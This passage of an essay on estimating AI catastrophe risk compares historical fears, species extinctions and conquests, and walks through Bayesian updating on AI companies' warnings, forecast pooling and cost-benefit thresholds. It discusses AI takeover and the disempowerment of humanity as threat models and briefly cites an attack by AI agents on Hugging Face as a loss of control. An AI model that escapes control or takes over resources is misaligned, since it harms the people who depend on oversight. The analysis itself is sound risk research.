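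Szilard also feared that Germany would build the bomb first, so he persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project. Szilard was right that a bomb was possible, but Germany never came close to building one, and his warning helped to create the weapon he feared. By 1945 he was opposing its use on Japan. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have some reason to study his example, because they started their companies partly out of fear of someone else's AI.

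Biologists were more cautious. In 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer or other diseases. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that work could resume with safeguards that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

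No epidemic followed, which might mean that the precautions worked or that the danger was never large. But the American authorities relaxed the rules from the late 1970s, thousands of laboratories took up the technique, and there was still no epidemic. Most of the original fear was therefore probably unfounded, though the safeguards may have prevented some accidents while scientists were learning.

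| Fear | Result |
|---|---|
| An atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere | Unfounded |
| A chain reaction could make an enormously powerful bomb | Founded |
| Germany would build the bomb first | Reasonable at the time, but wrong |
| Altered bacteria could cause an epidemic | Mostly unfounded; precautions may have averted some accidents |

Four past fears are far too few to establish a base rate. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* looked for cases in which private groups had restrained a risky technology largely without government help, and found only six that somewhat resembled AI development, including Szilard's campaign and Asilomar. Such a list would leave out scientists who worried briefly, did nothing and turned out to be wrong.

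### Less capable species and societies

People who expect disaster often compare humanity's position with that of animals when humans arrived. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* points out that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and suggests that humanity's fate could depend on machines in the same way.

About half of the world's species of very large land animals died out within a few tens of thousands of years as humans spread. Using this as the base rate would put the chance of extinction by superintelligence at 50%. But humans are only one of several intelligent species. Freitas-Groff divided the 50% by the eight living species of great ape, since he knew of no extinctions caused by the other seven, and got about 6%. Dividing by the roughly 450 primate species instead gives 0.1%.

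He also looked at mammals that people introduced to islands. Each new predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6%, while new plant-eaters made no difference. This suggests that a newcomer's goals matter as well as its abilities, which is also why researchers work on alignment.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, objects that intelligence alone doesn't give one species power over another, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. Another objection is that people design AI and can try to shape its aims before it becomes powerful, whereas mammoths did not design humans. In the comparison's favor, Freitas-Groff notes that an AI able to improve itself could surpass people by much more than people surpassed apes.

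One objection to this comparison is that hunting and disease also killed many of these animals, and an AI would not need to hunt for food. Freitas-Groff answers that both are examples of a species spreading without regard for others, and that an AI could use land and energy with the same disregard.

Human societies have also encountered more powerful ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred soldiers, and the Aztec empire fell within about two years. Smallpox and tens of thousands of local allies contributed heavily to the defeat, so superior technology explains only part of it. Other societies adapted or fought back. Japan industrialised within a few decades of the arrival of American warships in 1853, and Ethiopia defeated an Italian army in 1896.

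Conquered peoples usually lost control of their land without dying out. Freitas-Groff left them out of his estimates of extinction because many of the groups that vanished had merged into larger ones. Across his other comparison classes, he found that a powerful newcomer was much more likely to take control of resources than to wipe everyone out. His averages for the share of humanity's resources that AI would control by 2070 ranged from 16 to 26%. If these comparisons apply to AI, permanent disempowerment is a more likely catastrophe than extinction.

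### Hanson and Yudkowsky on choosing a class

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky have argued about such comparisons for many years. In an October 2005 exchange recorded in Hanson (2005), *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky said no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view. Hanson suggested collecting every case in which someone had predicted a supposedly unprecedented event and counting how often the event happened.

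Yudkowsky replied that Hanson had a good idea of what he would find before he chose his reference class. He said one could as easily collect predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N, whereas in Kahneman's story about the textbook, the right comparison had been obvious to everyone. Hanson answered that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple formulas often predict better than experts.

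Hanson used his own outside view to argue, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that history has been a series of abrupt jumps to much faster growth and that another might be close. Yudkowsky's later post gives the figures.

| What was growing | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years |
| The number of human hunters | 230,000 years |
| The number of farmers | 860 years |
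| The industrial economy | 15 years, at its recent pace |

Each jump shortened the doubling time by a factor of about 60 to 270. Dividing 15 years by these factors gives a doubling time of roughly 3 to 14 weeks. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson's extrapolation gave an even shorter time of one or two weeks. Taw also took an outside view but concluded that nothing much would happen.

Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. If he had to play, he said, he would compare self-improving AI with the origin of life and the point at which human design began to outdo evolution. At either point, anyone who had expected things to continue much as before would have looked "pathetically overconservative". Whatever happened with AI, someone could say afterwards that it had resembled the cases in their own class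 all along.

Yudkowsky accepted that outside views work in some cases. In one experiment, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline and finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they usually finished, the students said one day before. The outside view worked there, he argued, because the new essay was as similar to the past ones as those were to each other. He objected to people citing such experiments to end arguments about AI, where the cases differ enormously. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"*.

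Hanson, replying under the post, called it unfair to describe him as trying to end the discussion, since he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length. He saw inside and outside views as two ends of a scale, with outside views using familiar surface features and inside views using longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes. He asked Yudkowsky to check how well others had made predictions using ideas such as "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to list the past events without their labels and see how much they implied about AI. He thought the invention of farming would then imply very little.

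Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how aliens would treat us. Hanson thought the obvious guide was what had happened when human societies met. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't equally obvious to expect very peaceful aliens, since such meetings had become more peaceful as technology advanced. The same history can support either prediction, which is also a reason to be careful about comparing superintelligence with Cortés.

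Yudkowsky was right that a reference class alone can't settle the question, but his criticism also applies to him. He chose the origin of life and human design as comparisons after he had already concluded that AI would change everything. He said he would rather reason about causes and make only vague predictions, but that method has no record of success on questions like this one either. A later post, *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025), argues that base rates suit ordinary projects but may not apply to AI, an excuse that almost any forecaster attached to a theory could make.

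Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection "informative but not all that damning". Some classes are more plausible than others, and a list at least shows which comparison a person needs to reach a very high or very low number. In his list, the high numbers come mostly from comparisons with humans' effect on other animals.

### How to test a comparison

An observer can apply three tests to any class that someone offers.

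Past cases make a better comparison if the person using them chose them before knowing the answer. A sceptic who wants to use failed predictions should write down what counts as a prediction and what counts as failure, and only then look for cases. It is better still if someone with no opinion about AI collects them.

The next test is whether the search would have found cases that point the other way. Freitas-Groff started from an existing timeline of inventions, which made it harder to leave out inconvenient ones, though he decided which inventions were threatening. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Katja Grace's studies of Szilard and Asilomar. MIRI's *New report* (2015) explains that people sometimes cited Asilomar as a success, and that MIRI wanted to check whether the story was true. That was a good reason to study it, but cases that people already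 cite as successes can't show how often scientists' warnings succeed.

Finally, the past case should resemble the present one in something that helped cause the past outcome. Miller and Hubinger both predicted a catastrophe, but Miller was wrong because the Book of Daniel does not contain the date of the end of the world, not because he predicted a catastrophe.

| Class | Would the search find contrary cases? | Does the likeness bear on the cause? |
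|---|---|---|
| Failed doomsday predictions | Not if they involved extinction | Only on why people believe, not on what AI can do |
| Powerful technologies | Mostly, but not extinctions | Yes, if AI remains a tool |
| Companies that hid dangers | No, because harm made them famous | Partly; insiders know their product, but these companies denied the danger |
| Scientists who warned | Poorly, because quiet false alarms leave little trace | Partly; they understood their field but not always its effects |
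| More capable species | Yes, if apes and invasive animals count | Disputed, because people can design AI |

The right comparison also depends on what an observer wants to find out. Comparing a speaker to failed prophets, tobacco executives or worried physicists can help an observer decide how much to trust that speaker. Inventions and invading species are comparisons for AI itself. Taw used a record of mistaken believers to estimate how likely a machine was to transform the world, but that record cannot show how likely this is.

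A better comparison class for judging the companies would contain every public warning, over some fixed period, in which a firm or its senior scientists said their own product could cause a disaster that had not yet happened. A historian could search newspapers and regulators' files for these warnings, including the forgotten ones, and record which dangers proved real. Few would concern extinction, but the list would show how often people who warn about their own work are right.

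## How far the warnings should move an estimate: worked calculations

Nobody has compiled such a list, so anyone calculating how much a company's warning should change their mind has to guess the inputs. The guesses are still worth writing down, because the arithmetic shows which of them matter. The inputs in this section are illustrations, not estimates, and readers can replace them with their own.

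In these calculations, "the danger is real" means that AI will cause a catastrophe by some fixed date if the companies carry on as they are. Without that last condition, a warning that people heeded in time would count as false.

Bayes' rule in odds form gives the effect of a warning:

odds after the warning = odds before it × (probability of the warning if the danger is real ÷ probability of the warning if it is not)

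The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, and the odds before the warning might come from a base rate.

### One warning

Suppose a leading AI company would warn of catastrophe with probability 0.8 if the danger were real. If the danger were not real, the company might still warn, with probability 0.3 as promotion and 0.2 through honest error, or 0.5 in total. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. An observer who put the probability of real danger at 1% before the warning moves to only 1.6%, and one who started at 10% moves to 15%.

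Suppose the observer becomes convinced that this company would not issue warnings to promote itself, perhaps because its warnings clearly cost it money. Honest error is then the only remaining explanation for a false warning, and the ratio rises to 0.8/0.2, or 4. If independent specialists then check the insiders' reasoning and the observer lowers the probability of honest error to 0.05, the ratio becomes 16.

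| Probability of a false warning through promotion | Through honest error | Likelihood ratio | A prior of 1% becomes | A prior of 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.6% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 2.3 | 2.3% | 20% |
| 0 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.9% | 31% |
| 0 | 0.05 | 16 | 14% | 64% |

Proof of sincerity can raise the ratio a good deal at first, but not above 4 while honest error stays at 0.2. Once an observer is sure that Coxon and Hubinger mean what they say, another colleague's resignation at personal sacrifice adds very little, and evidence that the insiders reason well would add much more. For an observer who still suspects a sales pitch, proof of sincerity would add more, since better reasoning alone raises the ratio only from 1.6 to 2.3.

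The ratio of 4 is also a little too high, because it treats every warning about a real danger as sincere. A promoter would presumably advertise a real danger too. If promotion accounts for 0.3 of the 0.8, a sincere warning has probability 0.5 when the danger is real and 0.2 when it isn't. The ratio is then 2.5, and a prior of 10% becomes 22%.

### What silence would have meant

With the original inputs, the company keeps quiet with probability 0.2 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it is not. Silence therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers an observer's estimate from 10% to 4.3%.

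Anyone who raises their estimate when a company warns must lower it when the company says nothing. Suppose an observer starts at 10% and expects a warning with probability 53% and silence with probability 47%. Their estimate would rise to 15.1% after a warning and fall to 4.3% after silence, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, equals the original 10%. If the average were higher or lower, the observer would already expect their estimate to rise or fall, and should have changed it before learning whether the company warned.

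LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* adds that the changes have to balance in size as well as direction. With a ratio of 16, a warning would have a probability of only 12.5% and would raise the observer's estimate from 10% to 64%. Silence, the usual result, would lower it only to 2.3%.

Some common reactions break this rule. A sceptic who dismisses the warnings as hype, but would have taken silence as proof that even AI's builders weren't worried, treats both as reassurance. A worried person who takes any warning as a confession and any silence as a cover-up makes the same mistake in the other direction. Someone who would dismiss both is consistent, but learns nothing from whether companies warn and must base their estimate on other evidence.

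An observer could consistently treat silence, rather than a warning, as evidence of danger. Tobacco companies denied a real danger, and someone who expects the same of AI companies might put the probability of a warning at 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.5 if it isn't. Silence would then raise a 10% estimate to about 12%, but a warning would have to lower it to about 8%. People who cite the tobacco companies and also find Anthropic's warnings alarming therefore need a reason to think AI companies behave differently.

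### Hearing the same warning again

Suppose the observer who moved from 10% to 15% hears the company repeat its warning. If each warning were separate evidence with a ratio of 1.6, the second would raise the estimate to 22%, and ten would raise it to 92%, which is more confidence than ten statements from one company justify.

A company that warned in May will probably warn again in September whether or not the danger is real. If the probability of a repeat is 0.95 when the danger is real and 0.9 when it isn't, the second warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, and the observer's estimate moves from 15.1% to 15.8%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that multiplying odds is correct for reports that rest on independent evidence and start from the same prior. When reports share evidence, multiplying counts the same facts twice. The same applies to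 warnings from colleagues whose errors are correlated.

A repeated warning can still matter if it contains something new. Amodei's September essay described the attack on Hugging Face, which was evidence about AI agents. But an observer who had read about the attack in July and adjusted their estimate then should not adjust it again because Amodei mentioned it.

People should also adjust their estimates now for warnings they expect later. Carlsmith describes people becoming much more worried about AI each time a better model appears, even though they could have predicted it would. He admits to having had this gut reaction himself. Someone who already expects to find the AI of 2030 frightening has a reason to be more worried today.

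He also sets limits on how much more worried a consistent person can expect to become. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% should see at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. Otherwise the average of their possible future estimates would be above 1%, even if all the other estimates were zero.

Within those limits, a person can reasonably expect to grow more worried. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040 and would carry a 10% risk of catastrophe. Their total estimate is 8%. Their estimate will probably rise to 10% when superintelligence arrives, but this is balanced by a 20% chance that it doesn't arrive and their estimate falls to zero.

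### Combining an inside estimate with an outside one

Suppose an observer estimates the same risk at 20% on an inside view, based on how AI systems work, and at 0.4% on an outside view. The worried participants and the superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies were about this far apart.

The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 20% and 0.4% is 10.2%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls the plain average the most popular way to combine experts' forecasts. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The observer converts both figures to odds, multiplies them and takes the square root:

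√(0.25 × 0.00402) = 0.0317

Odds of 0.0317 to 1 are a probability of about 3.1%, less than a third of the ordinary average.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the ordinary average for cases where one source is right but nobody knows which. If 20% and 0.4% are equally likely to be the correct figure, the risk is 10.2%. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge". The answer is yes with probability 30% if the question means the English city and 80% if it means the one in Massachusetts, so someone who has no idea which is meant should say 55%.

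The post's other argument is that the geometric mean can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give a different outcome 50% and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of the odds gives every outcome 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. The ordinary average gives each outcome a third.

Supporters of the geometric mean reply that strong evidence of a tiny risk should count, but that the ordinary average hardly changes when a low estimate becomes much lower. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes this case for logarithmic pooling, the general method that includes the geometric mean. If the outside estimate fell a hundredfold, from 0.4% to 0.004%, the ordinary average would fall only from 10.2% to 10.0%, while the geometric mean would fall from 3.1% to 0.3%.

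Each method is vulnerable to a different kind of bad source. If one person says 20% and a careless one says "one in a trillion", the geometric mean is 0.00005%. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the opposite example, in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The ordinary average is about 1%, which would make a ticket look like a bargain.

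The geometric mean has another attraction for an observer who expects more evidence. Suppose a warning with a ratio of 4 arrives. The geometric mean gives 11% whether the observer combines the two estimates before or after updating on the warning. The ordinary average gives 31% if the observer combines the estimates first, but 26% if the observer updates each one first (to 50% and 1.6%).

The warning was more likely under the 20% estimate than under the 0.4% estimate, so it is also evidence about which estimate to trust. After hearing it, the observer should weight the two estimates 61% and 39% instead of equally. With those weights, the ordinary average of the updated estimates is again 31%.

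The geometric mean tends to do better in tests on real forecasts. Tammet and colleagues cite two studies of forecasting tournaments in which averaging the log-odds, then moving the result further from 50%, improved the scores. Another commenter on the post reports that averaging log-odds also beats averaging probabilities on Metaculus, a forecasting website. Those questions had checkable answers, but nobody can test whether the same method works best for human extinction.

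Neither average is right if the two estimates come from separate evidence. The observer should instead multiply their odds and divide by the prior odds, so that the prior counts only once. The result depends heavily on the prior.

| Where the estimates of 20% and 0.4% came from | Method | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| One of them is right, and each is equally likely to be | Ordinary average | 10.2% |
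| Separate evidence and a prior of 1% | Multiply the odds, correcting for the prior | 9.0% |
| Separate evidence and a prior of 50%, but both sources doubled their log-odds through overconfidence | Geometric mean of the odds | 3.1% |
| Separate evidence and a prior of 50% | Multiply the odds | 0.1% |

The choice of average matters much less when the estimates are close together and neither is small. For 20% and 40%, the ordinary average is 30% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 29%. As the smaller estimate approaches zero, the geometric mean keeps falling, but the ordinary average never drops below half the larger estimate.

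For AI, the ordinary average suits an observer who thinks the argument for catastrophe is either basically sound or broken. The geometric mean suits an observer who thinks two people are weighing much the same facts and overstating their certainty in different directions. For the first observer, the weights matter at least as much as the choice of method. If that observer gave the inside view a one-in-ten chance of being right, the weighted ordinary average would be 2.4%, which is below the geometric mean.

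### Whether one number is enough

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) objects to asking for a single probability because it mixes evidence with ignorance. Suppose only three sides of a die are visible, one marked with a star and two blank. Someone might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, since one of the three visible sides has a star. But the evidence guarantees only 1/6, and the true chance could be as high as 4/6 if all the hidden sides have stars.

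Lohn calls the lower figure Belief and the upper one Plausibility. He recommends that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. A worried expert who puts the chance at 25% and a sceptic who puts it at 0.1% might agree that the evidence for a catastrophe justifies a Belief of only 0.05%. Their estimates would differ because the sceptic thinks there is good evidence against a catastrophe, while the worried expert thinks almost nothing is known either way.

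These questions would help an observer find out what Hubinger means by 10%, but combining opinions would still be difficult. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. Their combined Belief is 32% if the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, and 4.2% if they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur. Lohn accepts that such varied results are an important shortcoming. Someone deciding whether to fund a precaution also needs a way to turn Belief and Plausibility into a decision.

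### From an estimate to a decision

People who disagree about a risk can agree about what to do. A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the loss it can be expected to prevent:

cost < probability of the catastrophe × share of the risk removed × size of the loss

Suppose a government treats an AI catastrophe as a loss of $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. That figure is far too low for human extinction, but it keeps the example modest. The government is considering a $20 billion inspection programme and a slowdown that would cost $500 billion, and it expects that either one would cut the risk by a tenth.

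| Estimated risk | Expected loss prevented | Inspections at $20 billion? | Slowdown at $500 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $2 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| 1% | $100 billion | Yes | No |
| 0.12% | $12 billion | No | No |

Inspections are worth their cost to anyone who puts the risk above 0.2%, and the slowdown is worth its cost to anyone who puts it above 5%. Someone at 1% and someone at 20% should therefore both support inspections, though they may still disagree about the slowdown. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate, at 0.12%, would reject both. If the government instead valued the loss at $1,000 trillion, the threshold for the slowdown would fall to 0.5%, and the person at 1% would support it too.

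A warning affects the decision only if it moves someone's estimate across a threshold. An observer who starts at 1% already favours inspections, and likelihood ratios of 1.6 or 4 leave them below the 5% needed to favour a slowdown. A ratio of 16 takes them to 14%, so they would vote for the slowdown. An observer who starts at 10% already favours the slowdown, but silence from the companies would have lowered their estimate to 4.3%, too low to support it.

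Two people with the same estimate of the risk can still disagree about how much of it a precaution would remove. Someone who thinks a slowdown would hand the lead to a careless rival may believe it adds to the danger, and then no estimate of the risk, however high, would justify it. Chappell (2026), in *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, complains of a similar confusion among philosophers who dismiss AI risk, because it is usually unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't.

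Doing the sum explicitly is useful because people do it badly by intuition. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov et al. (2026) tested how much people value warnings of different quality in an experiment with real payments. The participants' choices suggested that they failed to work out how the frequency of false alarms and missed dangers would affect the cost of relying on a warning.

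### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

Under the formula, a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small, and this leads to uncomfortable conclusions. If ten billion people were born every century for the next billion years, there would be 10^17 future people. A measure that lowered the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 100,000 lives on average. A government that counted future people equally would have to choose the measure over a health programme certain to save 50,000 lives.

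Philosophers call this willingness to let tiny probabilities decide everything "fanaticism". *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows where it can lead with a series of trades. Each trade multiplies a person's remaining years of happy life by ten but lowers the chance of getting them by 0.1%, and the person dies immediately if they don't get them. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of surviving.

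Refusing to give tiny probabilities so much weight also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of uncertain choices has at least one of three unattractive features. It may recommend giving up any certain benefit for a minute chance of something vastly better. It may permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. Or it may reject the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

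Philosophers disagree about which of these to accept. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* (2022) argues that rejecting fanaticism has even stranger implications than accepting it. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* compares decision theory to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects but fails at extreme speeds. On that view, absurd results in extreme cases are no reason to drop a theory for everyday choices. Tarsney's *Small Probabilities and High Stakes* (2026) takes a middle position, in which rational people may differ, within limits, in how much weight they give to such risks.

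Defenders of AI safety work usually reply that the probabilities are not tiny. A 1% chance is about half the chance of drawing the ace of spades from a shuffled pack, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The calculation for inspections also left out future generations and counted only one year of economic output, so someone who rejects fanaticism entirely can still accept it.

The objection is stronger against a precaution that would hardly change the risk. A single donor might lower the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.9999999%. The online *Summary* of Tarsney's case against anti-fanaticism argues for seeing this as a small change in a middling probability rather than a bet on something almost impossible. Tarsney thinks that a blanket refusal to give such changes much weight conflicts with very plausible principles, such as the principle that for every outcome there is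 a possible better one. A donor can accept this and still doubt that anyone can tell whether a donation lowers or raises the risk by a billionth.

The same doubt applies to larger policies when the numbers behind them are invented. A slowdown might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of causing it, say by delaying a technology needed to stop an asteroid. Without evidence for either figure, the government can't tell which is larger, and multiplying both by 10^17 lives doesn't help. Inspections are easier to defend because the agents' attack on Hugging Face is evidence that companies can lose control of their models.
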